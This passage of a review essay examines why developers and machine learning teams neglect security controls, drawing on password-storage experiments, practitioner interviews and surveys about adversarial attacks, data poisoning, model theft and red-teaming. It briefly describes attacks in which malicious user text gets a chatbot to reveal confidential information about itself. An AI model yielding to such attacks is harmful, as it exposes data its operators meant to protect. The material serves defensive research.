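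The professionals' best results were not significantly better than the students' in either version. However, the groups were so small that the researchers could reliably have detected only a fairly large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations. The students also had more chances at a high score because they completed more runs, a median of 12 compared with about nine. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021), a larger study of 948 players in 208 sessions of a tabletop security game, also found that no group of experts made significantly better decisions than anyone else.

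The simulation paper concludes, more hopefully, that experienced players learned to invest early by playing repeatedly. It bases this on the finding that professionals who completed more runs tended to achieve a higher best result, with correlations of 0.35 in the first version and 0.32 in the second. But the students' correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34. The paper marks only the professionals' figures as statistically significant, although a correlation of 0.39 among 29 people would normally pass the same test. A simpler explanation for both groups' correlations is that the best of 12 attempts tends to be higher than the best of six, even if the player learns nothing.

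The six professionals who improved fastest against fixed attacks fell by an average of 56% in the rankings for improvement when the attacks were random, compared with 22% for the top six students. The researchers think experience had made the professionals less flexible. Luck may explain part of the fall, since players who improve unusually fast in one round often improve less in the next.

In the game, five attacks always come, the company starts with no protection, and only early investors do well, so it does not test whether waiting is ever sensible. Every version also includes delays, so the results can't show how much better people would invest if protection worked at once. The game does suggest that people don't learn much about how early to invest from 15 years in security. Real incidents may be too rare to learn from, whereas a player sees five attacks in a few minutes.

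### Asking developers for security

Secure password storage is a preventive control that a single programmer can adopt or neglect. A website can store its users' passwords as plain text, or it can add a random value (a salt) to each password and run the result through a hash function, which produces a string that is very hard to reverse. The salt keeps attackers from cracking many passwords at once. Users can log in equally well either way, and the difference matters only if someone steals the database.

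Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, asked 40 computer science students to program the registration page of a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy programming tools were to use. Of the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. Of the other 20, two tried and neither succeeded.

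A lack of security knowledge does not explain this difference well. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) reports that, among the first 20 students, some understood security well but did not apply that knowledge, while others knew very little and still wrote secure code.

Students may not take security seriously in an exercise with no real users. Of the 28 who submitted insecure code, 15 said they would have protected the passwords for a real employer. To test this claim, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers online for €100 or €200 each (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They excluded one developer who suspected a study. Among the other 42, 13 of the 21 told to store passwords securely did so in their first submission, compared with four of the 21 who were not told. Most developers did not add protection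 unasked, even when they were paid for what they thought was real work.

When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords as plain text, the researchers sent a one-line message asking for secure storage. The 18 who received it took a median of about three hours to send new code, and 12 of them then met the researchers' minimum standard. These resubmissions closed the gap between the groups, with 14 of 21 freelancers in each now protecting the passwords.

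This suggests that most of the freelancers who left out the control could have added it with little effort. Several said that the client's task description should include security, and one asked where it was in the requirements after failing to find it. The client would suffer most from a stolen database, so a freelancer had little to gain from working an extra afternoon to add the control. One asked for another €20 to do so. These results fit unassigned responsibility and weak incentives better than a deliberate decision to wait until attacks become more likely.

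The higher fee had less effect than the request. Eleven of the 22 freelancers on €200 submitted secure code at first, compared with six of the 20 on €100, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Pay did affect who took the job when the task asked for secure storage: 11 of 31 freelancers accepted at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. Some who felt less able to do the work may have declined it, which could have made the request seem more effective than it was. But the equal final results suggest that the two groups did not differ much in ability.

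Much of the protection was poor. Eight freelancers at some point submitted code that stored passwords in Base64, an encoding anyone can reverse. Base64 text looks scrambled, and the researchers, playing a client who knew little about security, accepted code that looked protected. Of the 29 freelancers whose final code met the minimum standard, nine scored only 1 out of 7 for quality. Most of those nine had used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt. One explained that he had used this technique many times and had never had a security problem. The same kind of experience misled the students in the sampling experiment, and he would probably not have heard if a client's database had been stolen.

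*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports that 36 company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than students and chose stronger settings than either students or freelancers, but that asking for security still had a significant effect. These developers knew they were taking part in research, which could have made them more careful. However, *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports no significant difference when the researchers repeated the freelancer study without hiding its purpose.

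Code review does not replace an explicit request for security. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 44 freelancers to review working code that stored passwords insecurely. Almost half wanted to release it, even though freelancers in the study said they felt responsible for security. Reviewers were significantly more likely to notice security when the researchers had asked them to.

### Help and warnings inside the tools

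Tools can make a control easier to add, but developers may still not think to add it. Half the students in the Bonn study worked with Spring, a programming framework that includes ready-made code for storing passwords securely, while the others had to put the protection together themselves. Among students who produced a secure solution, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while the others scored between 2 and 6. But Spring's protection was optional, and none of the students who weren't asked for security ended up using it. Naiakshina and colleagues cite Finifter and Wagner, who found that developers almost never used the password protection that many frameworks offered.

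Gorski and colleagues (2018) built security advice into a programming interface, the set of commands through which a programmer uses someone else's code, so that a warning appeared when the programmer made a mistake. They tested it in a controlled online experiment with 53 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, 73% of those who received a warning and advice improved their insecure code. Some of them might have done so anyway, so the warning's effect may be smaller than that figure. The participants were also unusually willing to take part, since the researchers sent 38,533 emails to recruit them.

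Warnings may lose their force if they appear too often. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) notes the risk of "security fatigue" from continually telling developers to work securely. Secure defaults avoid this problem. A framework that hashed every password automatically would protect users even if the programmer never thought about attacks. Access rules for model weights can work similarly, by keeping new files closed to everyone until the owner opens them. A team can't make red-teaming a default, because people have to plan the attacks and fix the weaknesses they find.

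### From short tasks to teams

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to companies than their size. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith found that asking participants for security helped every group they studied, so they recommend using students in studies that compare conditions. But the groups wrote secure code at different rates, so the students' rates are a poor guide to what professionals do.

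In a company, a manager can make the same request by writing a security requirement into the task. That may work well for recording where training data came from, which is a clear job that an engineer can finish. It is less promising for data poisoning, because the engineer has to choose between defences that may not work, whereas the freelancers could copy well-known solutions for password storage from the internet. If the manager can't judge the result, the team could end up with a filter that protects against poisoning no better than Base64 protects passwords.

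The freelancers also had to add the control only once, whereas a company team has to maintain its access rules under the kind of pressure that leads to Repenning and Sterman's capability trap. The password experiments ended within days or weeks, so they don't show whether the effect of a request would last through a year without an attack.

People deciding as a team can draw on each other's judgement, but they don't always follow the best-informed member. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that seniority and outspokenness clearly influenced decisions in a game about protecting an organisation. A junior engineer who has read about stolen model weights could therefore lose an argument to a senior colleague who hasn't seen an attack in ten years.

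None of the experiments described here asked anyone to restrict access to a model, defend training data against poisoning or pay for a red team. *Balancing Risk and Reward in Cybersecurity Investment Decisions* (Kim, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) also used a simulation game, but studied how executives manage cyber risk in general. A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could hire machine learning engineers to train and deliver a small model, ask only half of them to protect its data and weights, and check six months later whether the protection was still in use.

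## What practitioners say in interviews

Experimenters have mostly studied passwords and imaginary companies, but interviewers have asked machine learning practitioners directly about attacks on their models and why they lack defences. Interviews can reveal reasons that experimenters didn't think to test. But people can only report the reasons they are aware of, and they find it easier to tell a stranger that they are too busy than that they don't care.

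### Interviews from 2020 and 2022

The first two studies are dated, since they came before most companies built products on large language models. Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, found that all 28 organisations they visited considered the security of AI systems important to their business. But only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, three said they secured their machine learning systems.

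The analyst who thought such attacks looked futuristic put them second because the organisation's main threats were malware and phishing emails aimed at particular employees. More worryingly, other security analysts expected popular machine learning libraries to resist attacks already, perhaps because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released them. Ten of the organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide robust models. Some of these people thought they were already protected, so they had not necessarily decided to go without protection.

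When asked which single attack would hurt them most, ten respondents chose data poisoning and six chose model theft. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to make offensive remarks. Even so, few of the organisations had done anything to prevent poisoning. The sample included no start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, including ten in cybersecurity. A more typical group of companies would probably have had even fewer defences.

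For *Industrial practitioners’ mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. They turned to start-ups after two multinationals assessed the risks and refused to take part. They found most participants through start-up databases, LinkedIn and email. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says they took place remotely because of COVID-19, so the year is uncertain.

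Participants drew their systems and marked where an attacker might strike. Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four saw the threat as somebody else's responsibility. A participant from a medical company couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling its model. Another, whose service let users upload images, said poisoning was not really a concern because the company had not observed much of it. Having observed few attacks is weak evidence that a company isn't a target, although a small start-up may be right that nobody would bother to attack it. A participant in cybersecurity had seen many ordinary criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, probably without knowing the research term for what they were doing.

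In eight of the interviews, Bieringer and colleagues heard about techniques that make attacks harder, but participants often used them for other purposes. For example, some had people check the model's work, and others retrained the model on examples that had confused it, because this improved the product. Teams can keep using such controls through years without an attack because they benefit from them every week.

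### Why 20 of 21 practitioners had no defence

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, tried to trace the causes of neglect step by step. Their study also predates 2025, but is still the most detailed of these accounts. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. The participants lived on five continents and had one to 14 years' experience. The job advertisement didn't mention security, and the interviewers avoided the subject at first to see whether anyone would raise it.

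Nearly half the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. Even if the participants had been a random sample, one in 21 would be compatible with up to 24% of practitioners having a defence. They were also younger than many practitioners, and people who take freelance jobs may have less contact with a company's security staff. The reasons participants gave are therefore more useful than the study's percentages.

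The first reason is that nobody required the participants to learn about these attacks. Machine learning produces more new research than anyone can read, and a speech researcher said that what one comes across can be coincidence. Participants mainly learned what their projects, compliance courses and degrees demanded, and the compliance courses covered topics such as passwords and phishing. One engineer had earned security certificates to reassure large clients, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning that those clients could have asked for. Some participants had heard of the attacks only from podcasts or social media. Three had come across the subject at university, and each could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in detail.

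Participants also had no good way of assessing their risk. They tested models for accuracy, which shows little about how a model behaves when someone tries to fool it. One data scientist invited colleagues to enter anything they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke the model, but such informal tests are unlikely to find a carefully calculated attack. Only one participant had tested a model against adversarial attacks before release, and nobody monitored models in use for them, so an attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

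Some of those who did think about the risk misunderstood it. An engineer at a company that offered its models through an open interface believed attackers would have to break into its internal systems to fool the models, but they could have worked out a misleading input by sending queries like any other customer. A data scientist at a bank trusted the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, but a dishonest client with permission to query a model could extract information from it without breaking in.

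Nobody had an overview of the whole pipeline. Data scientists often didn't know how others had collected or checked the data, and one took what the client sent and trained on it. A data engineer knew little about the models that would use the data. A poisoning attack happens while one team is collecting data, but the damage appears in a model that another team has released. The bank's data scientist had never worked on a project with the security team and described the two as living in different worlds.

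When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting the models, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the owner of the company. One engineer had removed private information from a dataset without being told to, because it felt like the right thing to do. Several others kept to the tasks their employers had given them, like the freelancers in the password experiments, most of whom protected passwords only when the client asked.

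An engineer with 14 years' experience said that project schedules were so short that there was neither time nor energy for defences. Loss of accuracy was another obstacle. A data analyst said that banks would not accept a less accurate model, because errors cost them money, and that the security staff would have to adapt instead. The engineer, however, thought customers would accept some loss of accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse.

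None of the participants knew of any ready-made tools, although several existed. Many would have looked first in the software libraries or cloud platforms they already used. Better tools would help them, but the password experiments showed that developers may not use a protection even when it is built in.

Only one of the 21 had implemented a defence, so the others were mostly describing obstacles they expected to meet. They may be wrong about how much a particular defence would reduce accuracy. An engineer who had tried one on a real model would be a more reliable source, but such engineers are hard to find when so few teams have defences.

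### The contractor who saw attacks

One participant, a contractor who worked as a data scientist with classified military data, reported seeing attacks on machine learning all the time. No other participant remembered a task that explicitly included such attacks or had colleagues who specialised in them. The contractor said the subject sounded like a "boogeyman" to many engineers elsewhere.

This contrast fits the explanation that teams neglect defences because they never see attacks. But the contractor's work differed from commercial work in other ways. Military systems have determined enemies, while an online shop may face fewer attacks, in which case its lack of defences might be reasonable. The contractor also had expert colleagues to learn from. One case can't separate these influences, but surveys can at least test whether companies that have had incidents are more likely to have defences.

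Not everyone who worked in defence was alert to the problem. Another participant had worked on radar for a defence contractor and regarded computer science and cybersecurity as completely separate fields. The military clients did not always ask for protection either. The first contractor's team had to convince private data suppliers that the attacks were real, because the suppliers' engineers remembered them, if at all, as something they had once read about in a paper.

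Defences are also expensive, even for people who have seen attacks. The contractor estimated that adequate protection would take three or four highly paid specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. A small company that heard this estimate might decide to wait, even if it fully believed the contractor about the threat.

### Whether telling people is enough

Near the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues explained adversarial machine learning and gave examples. Several participants became interested, which suggests that ignorance had been part of the problem. An engineer who classified oil and gas reserves talked about looking for a course. But when asked about responsibility, the same engineer said, "I always try to follow the rules that the company gives me". Without a company rule requiring defences, the engineer might well take the course and still leave the models unchanged.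 It is also easy to express interest at the end of a paid interview, and Mink and colleagues did not check whether anyone later added a defence.

Knowing about the attacks was not enough to make the study's participants defend against them. If nearly half of the 21 had never heard of the attacks, at least ten must have heard of them and still had no defence. Some of those ten understood the subject poorly, so better teaching might have helped them. But teaching would not remove the obstacles of time, money and accuracy that some participants named.

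Engineers may not know about attacks because they lack the time to study them. A software engineer in the study said that keeping up with the research would take more hours than the job allowed. If no project requires knowledge of an attack and no manager sets aside time to study it, a busy engineer will probably never learn about it. A company could offer a course, but it would also have to extend a deadline so that the engineer had time to take it.

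*We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) is a better test because most of its participants already knew about the remedies. Between June and August 2024, the researchers interviewed 25 developers in Europe who built general-purpose AI systems, such as language models, or added them to other products. The questions were about privacy, which includes protection against attacks that extract training data from a model. Google paid for part of the work and employed three of the researchers.

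The developers knew of many ways to reduce these risks but reported little use of any except a few familiar ones, such as removing names from data. They complained that the more advanced methods were slow or expensive, or made the model less useful. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but participants thought it too slow and were not sure it suited AI models. One developer believed companies could deal with leaks of training data if they were not in such a hurry to release models, and another thought a bit of effort could reduce all the technical risks.

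When the developers ranked five kinds of risk by urgency, attacks designed to extract or infer training data came last on average, and only one person put them first. Some reasoned that such attacks are rare because they require skill. This is a deliberate estimate of the odds, like the one a firm makes in Gordon and Loeb's model, and it may be correct. A few developers ranked a risk highly while recalling a recent incident, much as the students in the sampling experiment gave extra weight to the latest outcomes. The 25 developers produced 23 different rankings.

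When asked what would improve matters, 14 developers mentioned regulations, standards or guidelines, 11 mentioned tools for detecting or reducing risks, and 10 mentioned education and awareness. Some of the proposed education was for users and lawyers rather than developers.

The people Klymenko and colleagues interviewed probably knew more about privacy than most practitioners, so the difference between the two studies doesn't show that practitioners in general became much better informed. The researchers contacted more than 150 people on LinkedIn, interviewed 17 of them, and found the other eight participants through personal contacts and referrals. Participants gave an hour unpaid and saw the questions in advance, so people who knew little about privacy were probably less likely to volunteer. Thirteen of the 25 had doctorates, whereas few of Mink and colleagues' participants did. This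 selection makes the low use of protections more telling, because if well-informed volunteers seldom use the advanced methods, less interested practitioners are unlikely to use them more.

### Working with a coding assistant

People who know about a risk can also fail to act on it within the same hour. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini, an AI assistant. The researchers recruited the developers through professional networks, and none had more than five years' experience. Each chose a task, such as writing code that lets users update their profiles or fixing a program that mixed up different users' files. The instructions didn't mention security.

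Two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the assistant's code accepted whatever user ID came with a request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a risk he had not considered, that attackers could overload the system. The paper gives two counts of the participants who left security out of their first instructions to the assistant, 14 in one place and 12 in another. By either count, most left it out just after discussing security with the interviewers.

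Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistants shift security work from writing code to reviewing it. A developer who writes a function by hand has to decide who may call it, but one who receives a finished function has to notice that this decision is missing. Reviews come later, when there may be little time left. One participant admitted that he had become lazy and no longer read every line. Another blamed executives who pushed staff to use AI tools without understanding the dangers.

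The study had no comparison group working without an assistant, so it can't show that the assistant caused the omissions. Most students in the password experiments, who had no AI assistant, also left security out when nobody asked for it. The research setting may also have made participants less careful. One was satisfied with his result for the research but said he would not have accepted it at work.

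Several developers had invented their own precautions. Some limited what the assistant could do, a simple form of access control, and others kept standard instructions that included security requirements. Bappy and colleagues found that neither employers nor the tools supported these habits. A company could make the instructions a default for the whole team.

### When red-teaming leads to repairs

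In red-teaming, testers think of the attacks so that ordinary developers don't have to, but somebody still has to repair what the testers find. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, cite Feffer and colleagues (2024), who warned that a lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards undermines red-teaming. They advise organisations to set goals, choose realistic threats, and plan how to report and repair weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which is an argument rather than an interview study, adds that a company must check whether its repairs cause new problems. If nobody follows up on the findings, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

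People who can describe this process from the inside are hard to reach because, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out, companies often keep their red-teaming confidential. Its 22 interviews were with practitioners who develop attack techniques and datasets, and the interviewers prepared by reading the practitioners' published work. People who can publish their attacks may have had less trouble with management than those whose employers keep the findings secret.

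Ren and colleagues got closer to company practice by interviewing 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or did related work. They recruited the participants through social networks and personal referrals. Five were university researchers, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Most of the testing concerned harmful output, such as false disaster warnings, rather than stolen weights or poisoned data.

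Eleven participants said red-teaming usually began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before release. Although small flaws are easy to repair at that stage, fixing a flaw in the basic design could take months of extra work. Managers therefore have the most reason to resist findings about design flaws, even though these are the most important.

One tester said his team attacked an AI system for predicting the weather and invented reports of disasters, which the managers found entertaining enough to consider using in advertising. When the testers then got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied it, the managers were furious and ordered them to stop. The testers switched off the monitoring features that the attacks needed, but the defending team could not fix the weakness in the design.

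Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the defenders ought to win, to avoid trouble later. He also described a government project with six junior testers attacking and 17 senior engineers defending. Managers in such cases have seen an attack on their own system succeed, so their reluctance to fix it can't be explained by not knowing about the threat or not being able to see it. A repair would immediately delay the release, while a favourable test report would let it go ahead.

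The testers have reasons to describe managers as obstructive, and the managers of these two projects did not give their side. Some managers may have known that an attack would be difficult outside the test or that a later version would remove the weakness. Still, a manager who asks for a particular winner cannot learn much from the exercise.

A company can also keep red-teaming from causing it trouble by narrowing what is tested. One participant's team checked whether a social media bot used words from a list. An expert on a government project tried to make the system produce terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones. Such a test can show whether a company meets a rule about those words, but it can't find dangers that nobody listed. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety but was content to be the second least,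 because regulators would be unlikely to single it out.

Repairs seemed more likely when the testers were also responsible for finding solutions. At one company, team members attacked different parts of an app, recorded what happened, and worked out where and how to fix it. At another, a tester wrote up each problem and sent suggested improvements to the relevant departments. An outside standard could also give a finding more weight. A virtual fitting-room app did not at first meet Apple's App Store requirements, and a product director who wanted to release it there could hardly ignore that.

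However, one researcher said that testers who work closely with developers and know how they trained a model tend to look for faults in places the developers have already considered. Outsiders may be more inventive, but they have less influence over what happens to their reports. A company could use outsiders to find weaknesses and give an employee the authority to delay a release until the team has fixed them.

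Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, while the design is still easy to change. The interviews can't confirm that this helps, because nobody compared similar projects with early and late red-teaming. But early testing would at least weaken the main reason for resistance that the testers described. A manager who hears about a flaw in the second month can still change the plan, instead of having to choose between the repair and the launch date a week before release.

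## What surveys of practitioners and organisations find

The interviewers talked to too few people to tell how common each reason for neglect is, or whether teams that have had an incident behave differently. Surveys are better suited to both questions, although respondents may be unusually interested in the subject. In the 2026 surveys, security staff mostly rate how well their organisation has prepared for trouble with AI. The fullest statistical test of which machine learning teams have defences still appears to date from 2022, before most companies had built anything on a language model.

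### What 139 practitioners had seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, analysed an anonymous questionnaire from 139 people, about two thirds of them machine learning engineers, researchers or data scientists. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had encountered at least one circumvention of their AI systems or workflows. The researchers then asked for a short description, and most of the apparent attacks on models disappeared:

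| What the 24 respondents described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on the model itself | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another kind of attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

Even the five cases are doubtful. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In a third, job seekers had spammed a system to work out how to do well in it. One of the two poisoning cases was described only vaguely. In the other, a partner company's staff, who were supposed to label training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant to them most often explained that outsiders had no access to their data, but that would not have stopped these labellers.

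Five out of 139 is 3.6%, and with a sample of this size the true share could be between about 1% and 8%. The question had no time limit, so this is not a yearly rate. It is also weak evidence about models in regular use, because 56 of the respondents worked for organisations that were only starting to develop models or were still getting them into production.

The sample could be unrepresentative in either direction. The researchers recruited many respondents from online communities, including one for a software toolkit on adversarial robustness, and nine people they contacted declined because they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant. Those who took part probably knew more about attacks than most practitioners do. But about a quarter of the sample may have been academics without industry experience, who would have had less chance of seeing an attack.

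### Incidents and the number of defences

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many of seven general mitigations, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, each organisation had. The answers don't show which organisations filtered poisoned data out of their training sets. Respondents reported more mitigations if they had encountered a circumvention (p = 0.012), if they thought an attack in the next 12 months was likely (p = 0.013), or if their organisation had used models in production for longer (p = 0.004). A p-value of 0.012 means that, if there were no real association, chance would produce one at least this strong in about one survey in 80. The p-values don't show how many more mitigations these organisations had.

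Organisation size made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that small companies go without such measures because they lack staff, but the researchers planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a smaller one.

The association with past circumventions may mean that organisations adopt controls after something has gone wrong, as is commonly believed, but it could also arise because teams with controls notice more attacks. In a hypothetical group of 200 teams, half monitor their models, and attackers strike 20 teams in each half. The teams with monitoring notice 16 of their 20 attacks, and the teams without it notice four. A survey would then find monitoring in 80% of the teams that reported an attack and 47% of the others, even though no team had adopted it in response to an attack.

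A third factor, how attractive a target an organisation is, could also produce the association. A company that filters spam faces people trying to get past its model every day, and it probably needed defences before it had any customers. Grosse and colleagues' regression controlled for how long an organisation had used its models, but not for how attractive a target it was.

One result from the survey is weak evidence against the idea that better-prepared teams simply notice more attacks. The 40 respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and who would presumably be better at recognising an attack, didn't report significantly more circumventions than the other 99 (p = 0.15). But with only 24 reports in total, this test could easily have missed a real difference. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask when each control started and when each incident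 happened, or question the same teams again a year later.

Gordon and Loeb's model predicts the association with estimated risk, because a firm that expects more attacks should spend more on defence. Only 17.2% of respondents considered an attack in the coming year likely or very likely, and about half considered it unlikely or very unlikely. If those answers were sincere, much of the neglect was at least consistent with respondents' beliefs. Here too, adopting controls might raise estimated risk instead, since a team that writes an incident response plan has to think about what could go wrong and may then rate the danger higher.

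### Knowledge, concern and education

*I never thought about securing my machine learning systems* (Boenisch and colleagues, 2021) found that practitioners' awareness of security was low overall. Its sample was 83 people according to Grosse and colleagues, but 72 according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). Participants who developed models scored higher than those who only applied them. Grosse and colleagues could not confirm this difference, but they measured concern about particular attacks, while the 2021 score also covered ordinary cybersecurity.

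In the 2022 survey, the 40 respondents who reported knowledge of the attacks themselves were more concerned about the listed attacks and had more mitigations (p = 0.0024). General knowledge of machine learning was associated with greater concern about only two attacks, evasion and membership inference (working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data).

Grosse and colleagues also asked about an invented attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Some respondents said they were highly concerned about it, so survey answers about concern shouldn't be taken too literally. However, the knowledgeable respondents were not significantly more concerned about the invented attack than the others, so they don't seem to have been more anxious about everything.

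Knowledge might lead a company to adopt defences, but a company that has already decided to defend its models may then send its engineers on a course. Grosse and colleagues compare the relationship between knowledge and concern to the chicken and the egg.

Kakkad and colleagues report that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while those with a machine learning background were not. The evidence is too weak to make a good argument for teaching security to data scientists. The survey had only 12 respondents, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. The p-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work, but neither would be significant after the usual correction for the six such tests the paper reports. Ten of the 12 respondents had worked with machine learning, which left only two to compare them with. The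 paper is also inconsistent about privacy concern, which the text links to education and the table links to work experience.

### When leaving out a defence makes sense

Many of the reasons Grosse and colleagues' respondents gave for dismissing an attack were specific and plausible. One organisation took its training data from clinical studies it ran itself. Others offered no outside access to their models, or replaced them so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. Five respondents were plainly confused and dismissed evasion, which is an attack on the inputs of a finished model, with remarks about their training data. But most replies described the respondent's own system and read more like rough risk assessments than ignorance.

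Raff, Farris and Benaroch (2023) defend this kind of judgement in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. A robust model, meaning one trained to resist altered inputs, costs more to train, tends to be less accurate, and is still not immune. They argue that whether a company needs one depends on how likely an attack is, how often attacks come, and what the lost accuracy costs. They conclude that attacks are "less probable in most business contexts" and recommend other design choices that reduce the risk.

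A robust model differs from most security spending because its lower accuracy costs the company money throughout normal use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's model handles a million inputs a year. A robust version would make two more mistakes per hundred inputs, at $1 each, and would stop half of all attacks, each of which costs $100. The extra mistakes would cost $20,000 a year, so the robust version would save money only if the company faced more than 400 attacks a year. If each attack cost $100,000, one a year would be enough. A shop that uses a model to recommend shoes could therefore reasonably do without a robust one, while a bank could not.

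Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a related argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's output, and researchers use it to design changes that fool the model while looking harmless. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and universities, could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients this way.

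*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that watch a network for intruders. An outsider can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. According to the paper, most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources for the little they achieve in this field, and the most practical attack is to make simple alterations without any knowledge of the model.

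This argument counts against only one kind of defence, and it doesn't show that attacks on models are rare. If real attackers prefer crude methods, a company may still need protection against those. The argument also doesn't apply to stolen weights, since a thief with a password doesn't need gradients. A team that declined to train a robust model in 2022 probably made a sound decision, but that reasoning would not have justified leaving the weights in a shared folder.

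Language models have also made gradients less relevant. Kakkad and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT in which malicious text from a user gets the model to reveal confidential information about itself or its training data. The attacker only has to write a message. Apruzzese and colleagues' finding should therefore reassure a company that runs a public chatbot less than one that uses an image classifier internally.

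### Attacks that nobody counts

Raff and colleagues' method requires an attack rate, which many teams cannot measure. None of Mink and colleagues' interviewees, for example, monitored deployed models for such attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. It also makes the sceptics' point that researchers often study settings unlike those practitioners work in.

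The true share of respondents affected could be much higher than reported. If the 2022 respondents noticed only half of the attacks on their models, the share would be about 7% rather than 3.6%. If they noticed one in ten, it would be 36%. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The error is probably smaller for attacks that do obvious damage, such as fraud, because someone eventually notices the missing money. It could be very large for membership inference or model copying, which may leave only a log of ordinary-looking queries.

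Organisations don't seem much better able to count attacks in 2026. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people about AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack*, 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to managers or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence. An organisation that can't explain an incident it knows about will probably miss others.

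Public records don't supply the missing rate. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) combines several sources, including the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, and records of flaws in software packages. The most common threats it found in machine learning repositories were buffer overflows (in which a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved space for) and attacks that overload a service. Both are old problems that affect all kinds of software. The paper also reports that transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, made up 25.4% of the targets in its real-world attack scenarios. This is a share of known cases, so estimating risk from it would require knowing how many transformers were in use and how many attacks went unrecorded.

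So the sceptics had the better argument about one expensive defence, but neither they nor their critics can show whether attacks in general are rare or common. Better sharing of incident reports would help both sides. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked such sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states.

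### How a survey can arrive at 76%

Some recent surveys report far higher figures. Kroll (2026), a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, announced that 76% of organisations had experienced a security incident "involving AI applications or models" in the past two years. A research firm used Kroll's questions to survey 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers at companies with revenues of at least $50 million.

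This is more than 20 times the share of Grosse and colleagues' respondents who described an attack on a model. Part of the difference may be real, since companies used much more AI by late 2025 and Kroll's respondents came from larger firms. But the announcement does not define an incident, and its wording could cover an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot. In the 2022 survey, the count fell from 24 to five when respondents were asked for a description. Kroll also has an interest in reporting a large number, because it presents the result as a reason to invest in the kind of work it sells.

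People also often confuse attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. In SANS Institute's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026), 78% of organisations reported confirmed or suspected "AI-enabled" attacks. These include fraud with faked voices or videos, which can hit a company that has never trained a model. Similarly, the 61% of practitioners who used AI in red-teaming were not necessarily testing AI systems.

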